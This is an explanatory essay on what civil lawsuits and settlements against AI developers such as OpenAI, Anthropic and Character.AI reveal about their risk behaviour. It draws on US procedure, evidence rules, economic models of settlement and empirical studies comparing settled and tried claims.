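# What lawsuits and settlements reveal about AI developers' risk behaviour

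## How a claim against an AI developer ends, and what the ending records

AI developers are companies that build and train AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. In a civil lawsuit against a developer, a person, business or public body alleges that the developer broke a legal duty, and asks a court for money or for an order that the developer change what it does. Most of this litigation is American. Authors have sued over the copying of their books to train models, families have sued over the suicides of chatbot users, and in June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI over safety and deceptive trade practices. *AI Litigation Roundup* (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, 2026), a survey for the law firm Jones Walker, sorts the American cases into eight categories. Copyright is the largest, both in number of cases and in money at stake.

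Few claims against AI developers reach a verdict. Most civil suits end earlier, many in a settlement, which is a contract that ends a claim before judgment, usually for money and usually without any admission of fault. Commentators then read the settlement as a confession, a cost of doing business, or proof that the law works. Which reading is fair depends first on what the ending decides, which varies a good deal by the kind of ending.

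### From complaint to appeal

Suppose a family believes a chatbot contributed to a relative's death. Their lawyers file a complaint, which describes the injury, alleges how the defendant caused it and asks the court for a remedy. The remedy may be compensatory damages, which cover the loss, punitive damages, which punish the defendant and warn others, or an injunction, which orders the defendant to do something or to stop. According to the federal judiciary's website, U.S. Courts, the public can look up the complaint and nearly all later filings. Early news coverage therefore relies largely on one side's account, which no court has yet tested.

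The developer will often respond with a motion to dismiss. It may argue that the court has no authority over the case, or that the complaint describes nothing the law will remedy. To rule on the second argument, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let wrongful-death and product-liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI. Ryan and colleagues describe this as a ruling at the pleading stage, which decided what the plaintiff could try to prove but not how the company had behaved. A dismissal also leaves open how a developer behaved, since the developer may have been careless in a way that no existing rule covers.

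If the case survives, discovery begins. Each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, often in depositions, where the opposing lawyers question a witness before a court reporter. The family may then see the developer's test results and internal messages for the first time. The public sees much less, because journalists have no right to attend depositions and material exchanged in discovery does not automatically enter the trial record.

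After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants when no factual dispute needs a trial and the law clearly favours one side. This is usually the earliest ending based on evidence, though the decisive evidence may have little to do with the developer. OpenAI won a Georgia defamation suit this way in May 2025. The court gave weight to the company's efforts to reduce false outputs, but Ryan and colleagues call the holding narrow because the person who received the false statement knew it was false and never republished it.

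A claim that many people share can go forward as a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same injury. A judge must first certify the class. *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024), a primer from the US Congressional Research Service, lists the tests. The class must be too large for its members to sue together by name (more than 40 is generally enough), they must share at least one question central to the outcome, and the named plaintiffs must have typical claims and represent the rest adequately. In most suits for money, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones. Authors whose books one company copied fit these tests better than bereaved families do, since the circumstances of each death differ. Certification does not decide fault, but it multiplies the sum at risk, and the primer reports a concern among courts and commentators that defendants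 then settle weak claims because a loss could ruin them.

At trial a jury, or a judge if both sides waive the jury, decides whether the defendant is more likely than not responsible for the harm. The verdict doesn't necessarily show whether the developer was careful. A developer can win because the plaintiff failed to prove the case, and it can lose under strict product liability because its product was defective, even if it took care. The loser may appeal, but appeal judges mostly review legal rulings and seldom revisit the jury's findings of fact, so they may reverse a verdict because of a badly worded jury instruction. The parties can settle before anyone files suit, while the jury deliberates, or even after its verdict, according to the American Bar Association's *Steps in a Trial*.

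### The funnel from harm to judgment

Cases drop out at every stage, starting long before court. Researchers who study disputes describe a pyramid in which roughly 700 of every 1,000 grievances lead to a claim against the other party, 100 to the hiring of a lawyer and 50 to a court filing. An even smaller share of AI harms may lead to claims, because a person whom an AI system misinformed or screened out of a job may never learn that a model was involved.

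Few federal civil cases reach trial. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* (2025) lists 407,379 civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025. Of these, 60,674 ended without any court action, and another 318,461 ended after some court action but before the pretrial stage. Only 1,681 cases, or 0.4 per cent, reached trial, compared with 9,263, or 4.3 per cent, in 1990. Mass litigation can lower the percentage in a given year by raising the total, but the number of trials has also fallen by more than four-fifths. The table doesn't show how many cases settled, because those that never reached trial include dismissals and withdrawals as well as settlements. It also leaves out state courts, including California's, which have combined about a dozen suits over ChatGPT into one coordinated proceeding.

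### Private settlements, class settlements and consent judgments

In a private settlement, the plaintiff and the developer sign a contract in which the plaintiff drops the claim and the developer pays. A judge does not ordinarily review the terms, but either side can sue the other for breach of contract. Public records often don't show that a case settled, let alone for how much. Character.AI and Google have reached several settlements since January 2026 in suits over harm to users.

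A class settlement binds people who took no part in the negotiations, so Rule 23 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2019) requires a judge to approve it. Class members must receive notice, and the judge must hold a hearing and find the deal "fair, reasonable, and adequate". In most suits for money, members may opt out and sue alone, as roughly 350 authors did before a court gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement in July 2026. To assess fairness, the judge compares what the class will get with what it might win, given the cost, risk and delay of continuing the case, but makes no finding that the defendant did wrong. A guide for judges from U.S. Courts warns that once the two sides agree, the judge must decide "largely without any clash of views", because both now want the deal.

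A consent judgment is a settlement that the court enters as its own order, so the court can punish a party that breaks the terms. It suits governments, which often want continuing promises about conduct as well as money. It is ordinarily not a ruling on the facts, though it looks like one. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. California* (2000) explains that a consent judgment usually ends the claim, so the same parties cannot litigate it again, but decides none of the issues, so the underlying facts stay open in other litigation.

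The dispute in that case shows why. In a 1983 consent judgment, the Quechan Tribe received $15 million from the United States over disputed land. The Tribe had argued either that the government had taken the land and now owned it, or that the Tribe still owned the land and the government was trespassing. The payment was consistent with either argument, so the Court held that the judgment was too unclear to bar the Tribe from claiming water rights for the same land. It cited a 1953 tax case in which it could not tell whether an agreement was "based on the merits or on some collateral consideration". Someone who reads about an AI developer's settlement in a newspaper usually can't tell either.

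### Why defendants pay and admit nothing

A defendant that settles will usually deny fault in the same document. Trials are expensive and their results uncertain, so a company may pay to avoid one that it expects to win. If it admitted fault, later plaintiffs could quote the admission. Losing at trial can be worse, since courts sometimes hold a defendant to an adverse finding when new plaintiffs sue over the same conduct. Both risks matter to a developer with millions of users, because it has many possible plaintiffs. The plaintiff who settles may care more about the payment than about the denial.

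American evidence law protects this kind of bargain. In federal court, Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars both sides from using a settlement, an offer or statements made in negotiation to prove or disprove a disputed claim or its amount. California and other states have similar provisions. If the first family settles, the second family cannot use that settlement to prove that the company was at fault.

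The drafters' notes, printed in the U.S. Code (2023), give two grounds for Rule 408. The first is that a defendant may pay out of a "desire for peace" and not because its position is weak, which makes the payment poor evidence. The second, which the drafters gave more weight, is policy. They wanted to encourage settlement, and people would settle less if later juries could hear about it. So the rule does not rest on a belief that settlements carry no information. The drafters wrote that the strength of the first ground depends on the size of the offer relative to the claim. A company that pays $50,000 to end a $10 million claim has probably paid to be rid of a nuisance, while a payment of $9 million is harder to explain that way. A note from 2006 describes a compromise more sceptically, as "not very probative" of guilt.

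Courts may also admit a settlement for other purposes. In a criminal case that the notes cite, prosecutors could use the defendant's earlier settlement with the Federal Trade Commission to show that the defendant was on notice that similar conduct was wrongful. By the same reasoning, a developer's first settlement over a type of harm is weak evidence of what it knew beforehand, but makes it much harder for the developer to claim ignorance if similar harm happens again.

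Rule 407 treats safety improvements in a similar way. If the developer adds a safeguard after the death, the family cannot use the change to prove negligence or a defect. The drafters reasoned that an improvement is just as consistent with a pure accident, and they did not want to discourage companies from improving safety. They cited Baron Bramwell, a Victorian judge, who argued that people who grow wiser with time were not necessarily "foolish before". Both rules restrict what courts may hear, but investors, regulators and reporters can still draw the forbidden inferences and must judge for themselves how strong they are.

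### What an outcome might reveal, and what gets in the way

The outcome of a claim might reveal something about a developer's risk behaviour, which covers care level, activity level and candour. Care level is how carefully the developer does something risky, including how long it tests a model before release, what filters it adds and how fast it reacts to reports of harm. Activity level is how much of the risky thing it does, for instance how many people use the chatbot and for how many hours. Candour is whether the developer tells users, regulators and investors about the risks it knows of. These can move in opposite directions. If a developer halves the rate of harmful replies while usage triples, it has taken more care, but the total number of harmful replies has risen by half.

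Negligence claims are mainly about a developer's care, and claims of deception or failure to warn are largely about its candour. Plaintiffs seldom get to argue that a company should have done less of something lawful, so how a case ends reveals least about the developer's activity level.

Even when a claim is directly about care, the result depends on the legal rule and the stakes as well as the developer's conduct. In the Anthropic case, the judge held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that downloading pirated copies was a separate infringement, so the company's exposure came from how it had obtained the books. Expected liability is the probability of having to pay multiplied by the amount, so it is $100 million both for a developer with a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 billion and for one with an 80 per cent chance of losing $125 million. Both might settle for that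 sum, although the first has a strong defence and the second has hardly any. Legal costs, what each side knows about the evidence, and other plaintiffs, regulators or investors watching the case can also change the settlement amount or the decision to settle.

How strongly a settlement suggests that a developer was careless depends on how often careful developers also settle. Suppose 200 developers face similar suits and half of them are careless. If 90 of the careless developers and 75 of the careful ones settle, then 90 of the 165 that settle, or about 55 per cent, are careless. Learning that a developer settled should therefore raise an observer's estimate of the probability that it was careless only from 50 to 55 per cent. If only 30 of the careful developers settled, the estimate should rise to 75 per cent. An observer cannot learn from a single case how often careful developers settle.

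What does a settlement reveal about a developer's past conduct, given the other reasons companies settle? And does the prospect of paying change how developers behave, or do they treat it as a cost of risks they keep taking? The answers are connected, because if careful and careless developers pay about the same, a payment reveals little about how careful a developer was and gives developers little reason to take more care.

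## What models of settlement say a deal can signal

In economic models of settlement, each side compares the deal on offer with how it expects to fare at trial and chooses the better option. Both sides save legal costs by settling, so economists have to explain why any case goes to trial. The reason also determines whether careless developers settle more often than careful ones.

### The range of acceptable deals

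*Settlement* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2012), a survey of these models, begins with a dispute in which both sides have the same information. The plaintiff claims $100, both sides put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50 per cent, and a trial would cost each of them $10. The plaintiff therefore expects to net $40 from a trial, and the defendant expects to spend $60. Any payment in the settlement range, from $40 to $60, leaves both at least as well off as a trial would.

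The payment within that range depends on bargaining power. A plaintiff who can make one final demand gets $60, and a defendant who can make one final offer pays $40. If they split the saved costs evenly, the payment is $50, which equals the expected liability. A defendant whose trial would cost $30 instead of $10 does worse, because the range then runs from $40 to $80 and an even split gives $60. Two developers that behaved identically can therefore pay different sums.

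Under these assumptions every case settles, whether the defendant's chance of losing is 20 per cent or 90 per cent, so an observer would learn nothing from the fact of settlement. The amount would be a good deal more informative, since it would fall between $10 and $30 when the chance of losing is 20 per cent and between $80 and $100 when it is 90 per cent. Real defendants sometimes go to trial, so a fuller model needs some source of disagreement.

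### Disagreement about the odds

In the early 1970s William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould developed models in which the two sides may hold different views of the plaintiff's chances. Write *p* for the plaintiff's estimate of its probability of winning, *q* for the defendant's estimate of that same event, and *J* for the damages. The plaintiff will refuse any payment below *pJ*, minus its own trial costs, plus its own costs of settling. The defendant will refuse to pay more than *qJ*, plus its own trial costs, minus its own costs of settling. If the plaintiff's minimum exceeds the defendant's maximum, no deal suits both. Collecting the costs on one side of that inequality and dividing by *J* gives the condition for a trial:

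*p* − *q* > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

Here *C* is the two sides' trial costs added together, and *S* is their costs of settling added together.

Suppose plaintiffs sue a developer for $100 million, a trial would cost each side $5 million, and settling is free. The combined trial costs are 10 per cent of the claim, so the case goes to trial if the plaintiffs' estimate of their chance of winning exceeds the developer's estimate by more than 10 percentage points. If the plaintiffs put that chance at 50 per cent and the developer puts it at 30 per cent, the plaintiffs want at least $45 million, the developer will pay at most $35 million, and they go to trial. If a trial cost each side $12 million instead, the plaintiffs would accept as little as $38 million, the developer would pay up to $42 million, and the case would settle.

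Here, settlement depends only on the gap between the two sides' estimates of the plaintiffs' chances, not on how high those estimates are. A developer settles if both sides expect it to lose, and also if both give the plaintiffs a modest chance. A settlement is therefore evidence that the two sides roughly agreed about the case, and they may agree as easily when the developer was careful as when it was careless.

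Klerman and Lee (2025) point out in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* that the condition is enough to produce a trial, because no acceptable deal exists when it holds. Trials may also happen when it doesn't hold, since people who could both gain from a deal sometimes fail to reach one.

Daughety and Reinganum raise a deeper objection by asking why each side, if it knows the other's estimate, doesn't consider what the other may have noticed and revise its own. Two rational opponents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so lasting disagreement must come from private information or from bias. Laboratory experiments by Babcock and colleagues in the 1990s found that people in a litigant's position lean towards the estimate that suits them. To the extent that bias causes trials, whether a developer settles depends on how optimistic the two sides are, and is little evidence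 of what the developer did.

### Stakes beyond the case

The trial condition assumes that the developer would lose exactly what the plaintiffs would win. Often the stakes are asymmetric, meaning that one side would lose more from a judgment than the other would gain. Suppose other claimants would follow a successful suit, and a defeat would therefore cost the developer twice *J*. The developer would then pay up to 30 per cent of $200 million plus its $5 million in trial costs, or $65 million, to settle. The plaintiffs still want at least $45 million, so the case settles, although neither the developer's conduct nor the evidence has changed. If a defeat would cost the developer *α* times *J*, the condition for a trial becomes *p* − *αq* > (*C* − *S*) / *J*. In this example, the case settles if *α* is about 1.33 or more.

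The settlement amount can also mislead. If the two sides agree on $60 million, an outsider who knew the size of the claim and the legal costs, but not about the other claimants, would conclude that the developer estimated its chance of losing at 55 per cent or more, when it actually estimated 30 per cent. The distortion should be greatest in individual suits, such as a family's claim over a death, because a class action includes most of the claimants in *J* and leaves fewer who could sue later.

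A victory can also affect later cases. Che and Yi's 1993 model, as summarised by Daughety and Reinganum, considers a defendant that faces two plaintiffs in turn, where the result of the first trial shifts the odds in the second. If the defendant's chance of winning is above a critical level, it becomes less willing to settle the first case, because it expects a helpful precedent. Below that level, it becomes more willing. Suppose a win would save the developer in the example $50 million by discouraging other claimants. The developer puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent, so this prospect is worth $35 million to it. The most it will pay to settle falls from $65 million to $30 million, and the case again goes to trial. When precedent matters in this way, defendants with weak defences are more likely to settle, so a settlement is some evidence of a weak defence.

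Settling may attract more claimants. Briggs and colleagues modelled government antitrust suits and found that the prospect of follow-on private suits makes defendants settle with the government less often. They assumed that a settlement counts as an admission of liability. Rule 408 limits using a settlement to prove liability in court, but later plaintiffs can still take it as a sign that the company is willing to pay.

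### Why close cases go to trial

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) offers an explanation for the differing estimates. It places every dispute on a line, which later writers call "fact space", according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from what the law requires. The legal standard is a single point on that line. A defendant whose conduct falls on the wrong side of the point loses at trial, and any other defendant wins, so someone who knew all the facts would know the result in advance. The two sides don't know all the facts, so each estimates where the case lies, with a random error, and allows for that error when working out its chance of winning.

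In *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018) give the example of a car crash on a road with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. Each side's estimate of the car's speed may be wrong by 5 miles per hour. If the car was doing 50, the driver may think it was 45 and the injured person 55, but both conclude that the driver broke the limit, and they settle for a large sum. If the car was going far below the limit, both expect the driver to win, and they settle for a small sum. If it was doing exactly 30, the driver may think it was 25 and the injured person 35, so each expects to win and they are likely to go to court.

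Klerman and Lee illustrate this with numbers, measuring distance in standard deviations of the error, which is roughly its typical size. A plaintiff whose estimate falls on the legal standard puts its chance of winning at 50 per cent. If the defendant's estimate lies one standard deviation further in its own favour, the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 16 per cent. The gap of 34 percentage points far exceeds the 10 points needed for a trial in the $100 million example. If both estimates shift two standard deviations in the defendant's favour, the plaintiff's figure drops to about 2 per cent and the defendant's to about 0.1 per cent, so the gap is about 2 points and the case settles. The two sides disagree about the facts as much as before, but their disagreement now hardly affects the expected result.

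On this account, developers settle when their conduct was clearly bad or clearly good and go to trial when it was somewhere in between, so a settlement is a sign that the case was not close. If the stakes are equal for both sides, a payment near the full claim suggests clear fault, and one near zero suggests that the developer easily met the standard.

Priest and Klein supported their conclusions with graphs and simulations. More than thirty years later, in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, Lee and Klerman (2016) formally proved several of these conclusions and showed the limits of others. The table follows the five hypotheses they distinguish.

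| Hypothesis | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Cases that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. | Proved |
| Fifty-per-cent limit | If the stakes are equal, plaintiffs' share of trial wins approaches half as both sides' predictions become more accurate. | Proved |
| Fifty-per-cent bias | Plaintiffs' share of trial wins is closer to half than it would be if every dispute went to trial. | True if predictions are very accurate, and only sometimes true otherwise |
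| Asymmetric stakes | Plaintiffs win less than half of trials if defendants have more at stake, and more than half if plaintiffs do. | Proved for the limit in which predictions become very accurate |
| No inferences | Plaintiffs' share of trial wins reveals nothing about the legal standard or the people applying it. | False under a wide range of plausible assumptions |

The trial selection hypothesis describes a selection effect, a distortion caused by systematic differences between the cases an observer can see and the rest. It also holds in nearly all later models. Verdicts against AI developers are therefore a poor guide to disputes that ended in other ways.

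The $100 million example shows why unequal stakes push win rates away from half. Suppose the plaintiffs estimate their chance of winning at 50 per cent. If the stakes are equal, the developer goes to trial whenever it estimates that chance at below 40 per cent. If a defeat would cost it twice *J*, it goes to trial only when its estimate is below 20 per cent, so the cases that reach trial are the ones it feels sure of winning. Many courtroom victories for developers would then be weak evidence that developers in general had been careful.

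Priest and Klein thought selection was so nearly complete that nobody could infer anything from win rates. About 1 per cent of American cases reached trial, and they assumed the other 99 per cent had settled. But judges decide many of those cases on motions, and Klerman and Lee's better estimate is that around two-thirds of American cases settle. Their *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) had already shown that partial selection reduces changes in the win rate without eliminating them. If plaintiffs began to beat AI developers at trial much more often, that would be some evidence that the law or the quality of the cases had changed.

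The *level* of the win rate is harder to interpret. Priest and Klein did not model bargaining. When Klerman and colleagues added a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, close cases still tended to go to trial, but the results favoured whoever made the offer. A plaintiff who makes the offer settles nearly all the cases it would probably lose, along with those it is almost certain to win. It goes to trial when it is a moderate favourite. Plaintiffs could then win well over half of trials even though most were fairly close.

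### Offers that sort careless defendants from careful ones

In Priest and Klein's model, both sides are equally well informed. But a developer facing a new lawsuit usually knows more than the plaintiff about what its tests found and which warnings it ignored, an imbalance economists call asymmetric information. The first models of how this can prevent settlement came from Ivan P'ng in 1983 and Bebchuk's *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* in 1984. These are called screening models because the uninformed side makes an offer, and the informed side's answer separates strong cases from weak ones.

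In a hypothetical example, 120 developers each face a $100 million claim, and a trial would cost each side $5 million. Sixty developers were careless and have a 70 per cent chance of losing at trial, while the other sixty were careful and have a 20 per cent chance. Each developer knows which kind it is, but the plaintiffs know only the proportions. A careless developer will pay up to $75 million to avoid a trial, and a careful one up to $25 million.

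A plaintiff who demands $25 million will always get it. If the plaintiff demands $75 million, a careless developer pays, but a careful one refuses and goes to trial, where the plaintiff gets $15 million on average after costs. With 60 developers of each type, the larger demand brings in $45 million on average, so the plaintiffs choose it. All the careless developers then settle and all the careful ones go to trial, so an observer could treat every settlement as proof of carelessness.

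The same observer, judging the industry by its verdicts, would think it much more careful than it was. Plaintiffs win 12 of the 60 trials, or 20 per cent, but they would have won 54 of the 120 cases, or 45 per cent, if all had gone to trial.

Small changes in the assumptions undo this sorting. With these numbers, Daughety and Reinganum's condition implies that screening is worthwhile only if more than one developer in six is careless. If fewer are, a plaintiff who demands $75 million faces too many unprofitable trials. The plaintiff does better to demand $25 million, which every developer pays, so a settlement doesn't show whether the developer was careless.

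The sorting also depends on the courts. Most of these models assume that a trial brings out the truth, so careless defendants face much worse odds than careful ones. If the legal duties were so unclear that careless developers lost 48 per cent of the time and careful ones 42 per cent, a plaintiff would do best by demanding $47 million, and every developer would accept. These large payments would reveal nothing about care. Courts have had little time to work out what the makers of AI models owe their users, so some AI cases may be closer to this example than to the one in which the odds differ sharply.

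When defendants have many degrees of guilt instead of two, the plaintiff's demand sets a cut-off in the chance of losing. Every defendant above the cut-off pays and everyone below it refuses, so an observer can tell only which side a defendant was on.

If the plaintiff has the private information, the inference reverses. In one of Daughety and Reinganum's examples, the plaintiff knows whether its losses are $25 or $75, while the defendant thinks the two equally likely. A trial costs each side $10, and the defendant is certain to lose. The defendant's best offer is $15. A plaintiff with small losses accepts, since a trial would also leave it with $15, and one with large losses goes to court. Settlement therefore suggests that the losses were small. Something similar could happen in a chatbot case if a family knew much more than the company about the other pressures in a relative's life. The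 families with the weakest evidence that the chatbot caused the harm would be the ones to settle, so settlement would be a mild sign in the developer's favour.

### Offers that reveal what the offering side knows

In signalling models, unlike screening models, the side with more information proposes the deal, and the other side can try to learn from the proposal. In *Settlement and Litigation Under Alternative Legal Systems*, Reinganum and Wilde studied a plaintiff who knows its true losses and makes a demand to the defendant. A plaintiff with small losses would like to demand as much as one with large losses, so the defendant rejects high demands more often than low ones to make bluffing unprofitable. In one of the outcomes they describe, plaintiffs with different losses make different demands, and the defendant correctly infers the loss from the demand.

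The same logic applies when the defendant is the informed side and makes the offer. In the example of the 120 developers, careless ones lose 70 per cent of trials and careful ones 20 per cent. Each developer offers what a plaintiff could expect to clear by suing it to judgment, which is $65 million for a careless developer and $15 million for a careful one. Plaintiffs accept the high offer. If they always accepted the low one, careless developers would make it too, so plaintiffs reject it five times in six. A careless developer that offered $15 million would then pay that amount one time in six and an average of $75 million at trial the other five times. Its average payment would be $65 million, the same as if it had made the high offer.

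In this version, all 60 careless developers settle for $65 million, 10 careful ones settle for $15 million, and 50 careful ones go to trial. Someone who learns only that a developer settled should put the probability that it was careless at 60 in 70, or about 86 per cent. If they also learn the amount, they know for certain whether it was careless, so parties that keep the amount secret hide the more informative part of the deal.

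### Suits with little merit

Some plaintiffs would lose money by going to trial, because their chance of winning is small or the likely award is less than their legal costs. A defendant that knew this could refuse to pay and wait for the plaintiff to give up. In P'ng's model, defendants pay such plaintiffs anyway because they fear a trial. Bebchuk (1987), in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, objects that a defendant has no reason to fear a trial that would lose the plaintiff money, and considers two better explanations of why defendants pay.

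In a model David Rosenberg and Steven Shavell proposed in 1985, filing a suit costs the plaintiff nothing, but the defendant must spend money on a defence or lose by default. If responding would cost $200,000, the defendant gains by settling for anything less, even if it knows the plaintiff would drop the suit after a response. The payment reflects only the suit's nuisance value. Bebchuk accepts that this may happen but doubts it explains many large payments, because a defendant often has to spend very little before the plaintiff must start spending too.

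Bebchuk argues that defendants pay to settle empty suits because they can't tell them from genuine ones. Suppose a genuine plaintiff expects a judgment of $10 million and a trial would cost each side $4 million. The plaintiff would settle for $6 million, while a trial would cost the defendant $14 million. Now suppose half of the plaintiffs are bluffing and would drop their suits if they got no offer. If the defendant refuses everyone, it goes to trial half the time and spends an average of $7 million per case. Paying everyone $6 million is cheaper, so it pays the bluffers too. If 60 per cent were bluffing, refusing would cost only $5.6 million per case, and the defendant would offer nothing.

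In Bebchuk's full model, cases can have many degrees of strength. As empty suits become more common, defendants offer less to everyone, and more of the plaintiffs with genuine claims refuse and go to trial. Higher legal costs on either side raise offers, because they make a trial more worth avoiding. In this setting, a settlement is at best weak evidence of fault, particularly if the payment is small.

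A defendant can sometimes settle good claims for little, so a small payment doesn't prove that a claim was empty. Che and Spier modelled a group of plaintiffs who can afford a trial only if they share its costs. Daughety and Reinganum describe how the defendant can defeat such a group by settling with its members one at a time. Each departure raises the cost for those who remain, until they give up. Plaintiffs can resist by agreeing in advance to accept only offers that treat them all alike, or only offers that every member approves.

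### What each side knows when it settles

Which model suits an AI case depends largely on what each side knew when they settled, and that changes as a lawsuit proceeds. Before discovery, a developer accused of ignoring safety warnings has read its internal messages and the plaintiff has not. Screening models fit here, so a large early payment is some evidence that the developer expected the documents to hurt its case. After discovery, both sides have seen much the same material. Their remaining disagreements are more like the errors in Priest and Klein's model, and a settlement at that stage suggests mainly that the case was not close.

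Other disputes are about an open legal question, such as whether training a model on copyrighted books is fair use. Neither side has inside knowledge of how a court will answer it, so the developer's decision to settle depends mostly on the size of the claim, the cost of a trial and the number of other claimants waiting, none of which measures how careful the developer was.

Klerman and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that one side knows everything and the other almost nothing. In most suits, each side has some relevant information, and much of it overlaps. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, the plaintiff privately knows its losses and the defendant privately knows how likely it is to lose. They explain that if both sides' private knowledge concerns liability instead, plaintiffs with weak claims and defendants with weak defences are both more likely to settle. An observer who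 sees only that a case settled therefore cannot tell which side doubted its position. The settlement amount helps, but only if the observer can also estimate the damages at stake, both sides' legal costs and what the developer feared from later suits.

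## Studies that compare settled claims with tried ones

Researchers can rarely find out how often careless and careful defendants settle, because most settlements are confidential and courts don't rule on fault in cases that settle. A few studies have found ways around this. In one, doctors read insurers' files. Another used verdicts that medieval juries gave on settled cases, and a third used payment records that New York lawyers must file with a court.

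### Fault in settled and tried cases

The most useful modern evidence comes from medical malpractice claims, in which patients allege that poor care injured them. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) examined a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. Doctors from the relevant specialty read each file and rated the evidence of medical error from 1 to 6, with 4 or more counting as an error. The doctors found that an error had injured the patient in 889 claims, and that the patient was injured without an error in 515.

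Only 10 per cent of the claims with an error went to a verdict, compared with 23 per cent of those without. Screening models predict this pattern when defendants know more than plaintiffs. Patients were also paid more often when there was an error (73 per cent of claims, compared with 28 per cent of those without) and received more on average ($521,560, compared with $313,205). The chance of payment rose with every step on the doctors' scale, from 19 per cent at the bottom to 84 per cent at the top.

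These figures may overstate the link between error and payment. The reviewers could see how each claim had ended. They were told to ignore the outcome, but knowing that an insurer had paid may have made them more likely to find an error. Second reviewers reread a tenth of the files and agreed only moderately with the first reviewers about whether an error had occurred. *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"* (Studdert and Mello, 2007) found that payment was more likely to contradict the merits when reviewers thought the case was a close call.

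Earlier research was less encouraging. In the studies that Studdert and colleagues reviewed, 16 to 59 per cent of claims without merit received payment. In 1996 researchers from a well-known Harvard study of New York hospitals concluded that merit had no bearing on whether a claim settled. An article published by the Cato Institute criticises journalists and critics of malpractice suits for relying so heavily on that one result, which came from a small number of claims.

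In thirteenth-century England, some cases produced both a settlement and a jury verdict, which allows a comparison that modern courts cannot offer. Victims or their relatives prosecuted much of the crime, and they could drop a prosecution in return for money. In 1239, judges began sending defendants to a jury even when the two sides had settled. The jurors were local men whom the court expected to know the facts already, so they could reach a verdict without the prosecutor's help. In a case from 1247, John son of Benedict accused Ivo Quarel of striking him with a hatchet and having him jailed as a thief. They settled, but the jury found Quarel guilty anyway, and he had to promise the king forty marks, or about $40,000 in 2011 money.

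Klerman's *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* (2012) compared 60 settled cases with 123 that prosecutors took to trial. Juries found the defendant guilty as charged in 82 per cent of the settled cases and 37 per cent of the tried ones. (The 2025 survey by Klerman and Lee reverses these two figures.) Prosecutors abandoned another 57 cases, and juries declared 74 per cent of those defendants innocent.

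Much is missing from the medieval records. More than half of the known settlements lack a verdict, and in another 100 cases nobody recorded whether the prosecutor had settled or given up. Jurors may also have taken a settlement as a sign of guilt. Klerman argues that the missing cases would have to differ implausibly from the recorded ones to eliminate such a wide gap.

The reason for the gap is less certain, because the verdicts fit two explanations. One is that defendants had more at stake than prosecutors, since a convicted defendant usually paid a fine to the king and the prosecutor got none of it. Defendants therefore had good reason to settle cases they might lose. The other is that defendants knew better than anyone whether they were guilty.

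### What settled and tried cases pay

Since 1957, courts in New York City have required lawyers who work for a share of the client's winnings to file a "closing statement" when a case ends. Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017) obtained a court order to study 292,689 of these cases from Manhattan and the Bronx for *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*. The average settlement was $89,168. Plaintiffs won only 29 per cent of the cases that a court decided, but the winners received $315,187 on average. With losses counted as zero, the average judgment was $92,534, almost the same as the average settlement.

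If well-informed defendants were settling the claims they expected to lose, settlements should be worth much more than the average judgment. In a companion paper, *Maybe There's No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Helland, Klerman and Lee suggest that the cases that reached court may have resembled the ones that settled. In their model, the two sides agree on the plaintiff's chance of winning but disagree about the damages, and their errors are proportional to the size of the claim, so every claim is equally likely to go to trial. They also show that screening models, signalling models and Priest and Klein's model can fit the same data with extra assumptions, so the New York figures don't rule any of them out.

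The New York records measure money and the other two studies measure fault, which may explain much of the difference. A 29 per cent chance of winning $315,000 and a 60 per cent chance of winning $152,000 are both worth about $91,000 before costs. If New York defendants settled the stronger but smaller claims, the averages would match even though fault differed a good deal. There is some evidence for this difference in size from Leandra Lederman, whose work Klerman and Lee summarise. She found that American tax cases with higher stakes were more likely to go to trial.

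The kind of dispute probably matters as well. Patients in the malpractice sample won 21 per cent of trials and received $799,365 on average when they won, so the average verdict, counting losses as zero, was about $167,000. The average settlement was $462,099, nearly three times as much. The New York records mix malpractice with many smaller disputes, and half of the settlements were for $12,000 or less. Two drivers who collide may know about equally well what happened, whereas a hospital usually knows more than its patient. A developer facing a new suit is more like the hospital.

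### Cases that end without a trial or a settlement

In H. Laurence Ross's study of car insurance claims from 1962, 64 per cent of claims settled, 4 per cent went to trial, and 32 per cent ended with neither a trial nor a payment. Helland and colleagues suggest that the study's low trial rate may be one source of the figure lawyers often repeat, that 95 per cent of cases settle.

Treating every untried claim as a settlement can produce a much larger error. *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15* (Wong, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) examined 6,779 closed American claims. Only 22.8 per cent settled, while 65.9 per cent were dropped, withdrawn or dismissed, so the assumption would have been wrong for most of the untried claims.

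Settlement rates vary widely around the two-thirds estimate for American litigation as a whole. In the New York records, 84 per cent of cases settled, plaintiffs abandoned 13 per cent, and courts decided just over 1 per cent. Plaintiffs abandoned 22 per cent of the cases in which the lawyer never filed a suit. Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers estimated settlement rates of 58 and 72 per cent for two federal districts. Helland and colleagues think even these are too high, because court dockets record many endings only as "voluntary dismissals", which can follow either a payment or a plaintiff's decision to give up. Suits against AI developers can be recorded the same way.

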